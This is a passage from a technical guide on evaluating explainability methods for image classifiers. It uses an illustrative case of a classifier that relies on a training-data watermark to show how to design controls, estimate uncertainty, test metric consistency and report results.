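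Ratings are also a poor substitute for task results. In the loan study, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores, but counterfactuals had the larger estimated effect on accuracy. Someone who wants better decisions could therefore choose the wrong explanation by relying on a metric that predicts ratings, even if it predicts them perfectly.

### Presentation and skill

One objection to shared tasks is that their results depend on the layout and the participants as well as the explanation. Lai and Tan's results show how large such effects can be, even when the model and its predictions stay the same. Telling people that the model was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, made them follow it more than telling them nothing. When the message added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", they followed about 10% fewer predictions.

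Controls can separate much of the effect of participants' skill and the layout from the effect of the explanation itself. Random assignment balances skill across the arms, apart from chance differences. A sham explanation with the same layout but without the information shows the layout's effect. The ideal reader's score measures the information without involving people, so a high independent value with a low behavioural value suggests a problem with the presentation or the participants' skill.

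An evaluator can test each kind of explanation in two layouts to find out whether the ranking depends on layout. Suppose people reach 60% accuracy when feature scores appear as coloured words and 68% when they appear in a separate list, but 66% with similar cases in either layout. Similar cases would then rank above feature scores in a study that used coloured words and below them in one that used lists. The loan study partly avoided this problem for two of its arms, because it showed similar applications and counterfactuals in almost identical tables.

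These controls can't produce a ranking that holds for every layout and every user, because the results also depend on how an explanation is presented and what the user already knows. A radiologist may see that a highlighted region is irrelevant, while a crowd worker may take the highlight as a reason to agree with the model. If the intended users are radiologists, the study participants should be radiologists.

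## Assembling the evaluation and reporting it

Suppose some of an animal classifier's training photographs carry a photo agency's watermark, and all of those photographs show horses. The classifier may have learned to detect the watermark instead of the horse. The plan below tests three explanation methods on this classifier. All figures are illustrative.

The training data contain 10,000 photographs. 2,000 of them show horses, and 300 of those horse photographs carry the watermark. Each photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, and the watermark fills a 32-by-32-pixel square in the lower left corner.

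### Finding out whether the watermark matters

Before computing any explanation, the evaluator pastes the watermark onto 500 test photographs of other animals and runs the model on both versions. Suppose the watermark changes 200 predictions to "horse", while an unfamiliar logo of the same size changes only 5. The cause is then the watermark rather than the presence of a patch. The evaluator uses those 200 watermarked photographs as the queries because they know what decided each prediction. The original corner of each photograph also provides a natural replacement value for the watermarked pixels.

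The evaluator also needs comparison models that don't rely on the watermark. To make them, the evaluator pastes the watermark onto 15% of the training photographs of every animal, so that it gives no information about the class. Training five faulty models and five comparison models with different seeds shows whether a result depends on the choice of seed.

### Three methods and three claims

| | Integrated gradients | K-medoids prototypes | EK-FAC influence scores |
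|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The highest-scoring square of the image decided the prediction | Six photographs include every common reason for the prediction "horse" | Training without the 300 highest-scoring photographs would greatly lower the "horse" logit for the queries |
| Metric | Share of queries in which the watermark's square scores highest | Number of models whose six prototypes include one that depends on the watermark | Fall in the logit after retraining |
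| Control | Edge detector and comparison models | Random sets of six | Removing 300 random horse photographs |
| Sample | 200 queries per model | Five faulty models, 1,000 photographs each | 200 queries, ten seeds per removal |
| Result that counts against the method | No better than the edge detector, or equally high on the comparison models | No such prototype in one or more of the five models | No larger fall than after the random removal |

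The clean photograph would be a bad reference image for integrated gradients. It is identical to the query outside the watermark, so every pixel there would score zero whatever the model did. A blurred copy avoids this, but the watermark's sharp edges differ strongly from their blurred version, which may raise the watermark's score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) suggests using an edge detector as an alternative to random scores. Here, it shows how often edges alone would rank the watermark highest.

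Gevaert and colleagues also use Impact Coverage, a metric that compares the highest-scoring pixels with a patch designed to change the prediction. For a patch of k pixels, it takes the k highest-scoring pixels and divides the number that fall inside the patch by the number of pixels in either set. The watermark has 1,024 pixels, so if 600 of the top 1,024 lie inside it, the result is 600/1,448 = 0.41. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did best on this metric in their experiments, possibly because both produce coarse maps. The plan instead divides the image into 49 squares and adds up the scores in each, which is fairer to methods whose high scores are scattered over single pixels.

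For the prototypes, suppose a faulty model classifies 1,000 test photographs as horses, 100 of them only because of the watermark. A random set of six includes at least one of these 100 with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. Random sets would succeed in all five models about 2% of the time, but in at least four about 15% of the time, so with only five models, a method that misses once is hard to distinguish from chance.

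A watermark in a prototype doesn't prove that the model uses it. If 15% of a group carries the watermark, 62% of random sets of six examples from that group will include at least one with the watermark, even if the model ignores it. The evaluator therefore counts only prototypes whose predicted class changes when the original corner replaces the watermark.

For the influence scores, the evaluator adds up each training photograph's scores over the 200 queries and removes the 300 photographs with the highest totals. Counting how many of these are watermarked isn't enough, because ordinary horse photographs may also have affected the predictions. In a separate test, the evaluator removes all 300 watermarked photographs to see how large the fall would be if the method had picked exactly those.

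LDS is a poor test of this claim. A random half of the training data contains 150 watermarked photographs on average, and about 95% of such halves contain between 133 and 167. This number hardly varies, so a method could get a good LDS without detecting the watermark's effect. LDS is still useful if the evaluator also wants to claim that the influence scores are accurate in general.

### What the plan costs

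Input-removal tests require model queries. For the 200 photographs, a deletion test with 50 steps, three replacement values and a random control needs 200 · 50 · 3 · 2 = 60,000 queries, which takes a minute at 1,000 queries per second.

Robustness tests can take far more computation, because they repeat the explanation itself. Integrated gradients with 200 steps take 40,000 gradient computations for the 200 photographs. Gevaert and colleagues measure maximum sensitivity with 50 altered copies of each image, which would raise this to 2 million.

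Data-removal tests cost training runs:

| Purpose | Calculation | Training runs | Hours on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to explain | 5 faulty + 5 comparison | 10 | 10 |
| LDS | 100 subsets · 2 seeds | 200 | 100 |
| Removing chosen groups | 4 conditions · 10 seeds | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 250 | 150 |

The hours are based on a run taking one hour on the full data and half an hour on half of it. The four conditions are removing nothing, removing the 300 photographs the method selects, removing 300 random horse photographs, and removing all 300 watermarked ones. Correcting the LDS for training noise requires at least two seeds per subset.

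Once the 200 LDS models have been trained, evaluating another query takes only 200 model runs, whereas adding a third seed per subset requires 100 more training runs. If the budget is too small, the evaluator should drop the LDS first, since it takes two thirds of the time and hardly tests the claim about the watermark.

### Uncertainty from queries and from training runs

All 200 queries use the same retrained models. If those models happen to favour a method, they may favour it on every query, and adding queries won't correct this. The evaluator therefore has to resample in two ways:

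1. Keep the training runs fixed, draw 200 queries with replacement and recompute the mean LDS. Repeat this 1,000 times to get the standard error due to the queries.
2. Keep the queries fixed and draw 100 subsets with replacement, always keeping both seeds of a subset together. Repeat this 1,000 times to get the standard error due to the runs.

The two errors combine roughly as

total error = √(query error² + run error²).

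Suppose the LDS is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.01 from the queries and 0.03 from the runs. The combined standard error is 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.36. Resampling only the queries would give an interval of 0.28 to 0.32. Even a hundred times as many queries would barely narrow the correct interval, because the run error would still be 0.03.

To compare two influence methods, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and resamples the difference between their scores, because the same variation between runs affects both methods.

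For a claim about integrated gradients on one deployed model, resampling the queries is enough. The broader claim that the method finds watermarks in classifiers of this kind also requires several models, and five give only a rough idea of how much results vary between them.

### Do the metrics rank methods consistently?

A metric is a shaky basis for choosing a method if it ranks the candidates differently on every image. Krippendorff's α measures this consistency:

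α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, and D_e is the same average for any two ranks in the whole table. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a metric ranks methods A, B and C on four images. A and B each rank first on two images, and C is always last. A's ranks are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which differ in four of the six pairs of images, as do B's. C's ranks never differ. D_o is therefore (4/6 + 4/6 + 0)/3 = 0.44. D_e is 1.45, so α is 0.69.

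The metric can't separate A from B at all, despite the apparently good agreement. Without C, α falls to −0.17. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of images on which one method beats another, as Gevaert and colleagues do. Here it is 50% for A against B.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds for agreement between raters as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones. But Gevaert and colleagues recommend a small pilot study and, in their example with 64 images, discard only metrics with an α below 0.3. This much lower threshold is defensible because a metric that is unreliable on single images can still separate two methods when averaged over hundreds of images.

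Their own study covered 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, with 256 images from each. Most metrics had a low α, and no group of metrics was the most consistent everywhere. The metrics also correlated only weakly with one another.

Versions of the same metric with different replacement values correlated much more strongly. On ImageNet, the correlation between deletion with a constant value and deletion with a blur was 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that such versions are largely redundant and advise choosing one in advance.

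This advice goes too far, because it relies on correlations calculated across images for each method and then averaged, which don't show whether the ranking of methods changes. If blurring adds 0.1 to every score of method A and leaves method B's scores unchanged, both correlations are 1, but A may fall behind B. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by deletion changed with the replacement value, so testing several values is safer.

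### Do results carry over to other data?

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented LATEC, the largest of the earlier comparisons, which covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of settings. For each method, they tested whether the metrics agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the eleven faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of cases, averaged over the attribution methods.

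Averaging can hide how much a method's performance varies between metrics. Integrated gradients, for example, ranked first of 17 on deletion and thirteenth on sufficiency, with an average rank of 7.5. Klein and colleagues warn against averaging scores across metrics for this reason. They do average the ranks, but they also publish the individual ranks and their standard deviation.

They found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and models of the same type. By contrast, Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, a slower relative of DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on most ImageNet images but lost to it on most handwritten digits. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because LATEC's image datasets don't include tiny pictures such as the digits, and Gevaert and colleagues saw fewer differences among their three datasets of larger images. A ranking from ImageNet, unlike one from digits,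 may therefore be a reasonable starting point for the horse classifier.

Consistency can also depend on the model. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) combined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained. They then measured how much of the positive score fell on those two. With ResNet50, α was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. With VGG11, α never reached 0.6.

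However, this metric would miss the watermark. If every horse photograph had one, a map that highlighted only the watermark would score perfectly, because the watermark lies within the horse photographs. Fresz and colleagues describe the same problem with a background that only one class has, and add that a map that highlights a single pixel could also score perfectly. A metric can therefore be consistent without measuring what the evaluator needs.

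More recent work hasn't settled which metrics are reliable. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on models that read scanned documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another, but the researchers judged monotonicity and one version of infidelity unreliable. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, whereas on LATEC's images it ranked in the middle and its faithfulness metrics never passed the agreement test. Occlusion removes parts of the input, so it may have an advantage on metrics that do the same.

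### Testing the metrics on the watermark

Agreement between metrics doesn't show that any of them is right. Diagnosticity is a more direct check. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes the measure from Chan and colleagues and defines it as how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. The watermark makes this easy to measure because the evaluator can give each query a correct map, with all the attribution on the watermark, and a wrong one, with all the attribution on the opposite corner.

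| Metric (illustrative) | Correct map scores better |
|---|---|
| Fall in output after replacing the top square with grey | 97% |
| Fall in output after blurring the top square | 71% |
| Infidelity with random noise | 54% |

Choosing between the two maps at random would give 50%, so infidelity with random noise is useless here. Blurring may do worse than grey because the model still recognises a blurred watermark. These percentages apply only to a fault in one small region, and a metric that passes this test may still fail when several features interact.

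Wrong maps are also useful because they can score well on real metrics. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution by Poppi and colleagues that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

### What to report

According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), results from different papers can't be compared because replacement values, datasets and thresholds are inconsistent. Existing templates help but leave gaps. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for feature attribution includes whether the scores are signed, clipped or smoothed before display. Their example for an image classifier reports an insertion area of 0.74 but gives neither the test's replacement value nor a random control, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

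Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a card that records a metric's assumptions, its known failures and how a method could score well without being faithful. Authors must also state which metric takes priority if two give conflicting results. The card has no entry for whether high or low values are better. Their example for deletion treats a high score as good, although in *RISE* a good explanation has a small area under the deletion curve.

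The three tables below add these missing details. Each kind of explanation has its own table, and there is no total score.

| Feature attribution | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Faulty model 1, logit for "horse" |
| Method | Integrated gradients, blurred reference, 200 steps, signed scores added up in 49 squares |
| Replacement value in the test | Original corner of the photograph |
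| Queries | 200 photographs whose class the watermark changes, out of 500 tried |
| Watermark's square scores highest (higher is better) | 80%, interval 74% to 86% over queries |
| Controls | Random scores 2%, edge detector 31%, comparison models 4% |

| Prototypes | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Group | 1,000 photographs that the model calls horses, 100 of them because of the watermark |
| Method | K-medoids, Euclidean distance between last-layer activations |
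| Number of examples | Six |
| Loss of each prototype | Cross-entropy of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.64 in model 1 |
| Sets that include a watermark-dependent photograph (higher is better) | Five of five models |
| Control | 47% of random sets |

| Influence scores | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Method | EK-FAC for the "horse" logit, regularisation 0.01, tuned on separate retrained models |
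| Training examples removed | 300 with the highest total score over 200 queries |
| Seeds | Ten per condition |
| Fall in the logit (higher is better) | 2.1, interval 1.8 to 2.4 over queries and runs |
| Controls | 300 random horse photographs 0.2, all watermarked photographs 2.4 |
| LDS (higher is better) | 0.30, interval 0.24 to 0.36 over queries and runs |
| Settings for the LDS | 100 subsets of 5,000 photographs, two seeds each |
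| LDS control | Same method on an untrained network, 0.12 |

### A wrong report and its correction

A careless summary of the same results might read:

> Prototypes explain the classifier best, with a score of 1.00, ahead of integrated gradients (0.80) and influence scores (0.30). The average of 0.70 shows that the explanations are reliable. All three methods prove that the model relies on the watermark, so users can trust them.

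The three scores are a share of models, a share of queries and a rank correlation, so ranking or averaging them is meaningless. The summary omits the controls, and without them the perfect score for prototypes looks far more impressive than it is. Pasting the watermark onto photographs proved that the model relies on it before anyone computed an explanation. Nobody tested the explanations on users.

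A correct summary is only slightly longer:

Pasting the watermark onto 500 photographs of other animals made the model classify 200 of them as horses. Integrated gradients gave the watermark's square the highest score in 80% of these 200 photographs, compared with 31% for an edge detector. In all five models, the six prototypes included a photograph whose classification depended on the watermark; 47% of random sets of six would also include one. Retraining without the 300 photographs that had the highest influence scores lowered the "horse" logit by 2.1, compared with 0.2 when 300 random horse photographs were removed instead. These figures measure different things, so they don't rank the three methods, and they don't show whether the explanations help users.
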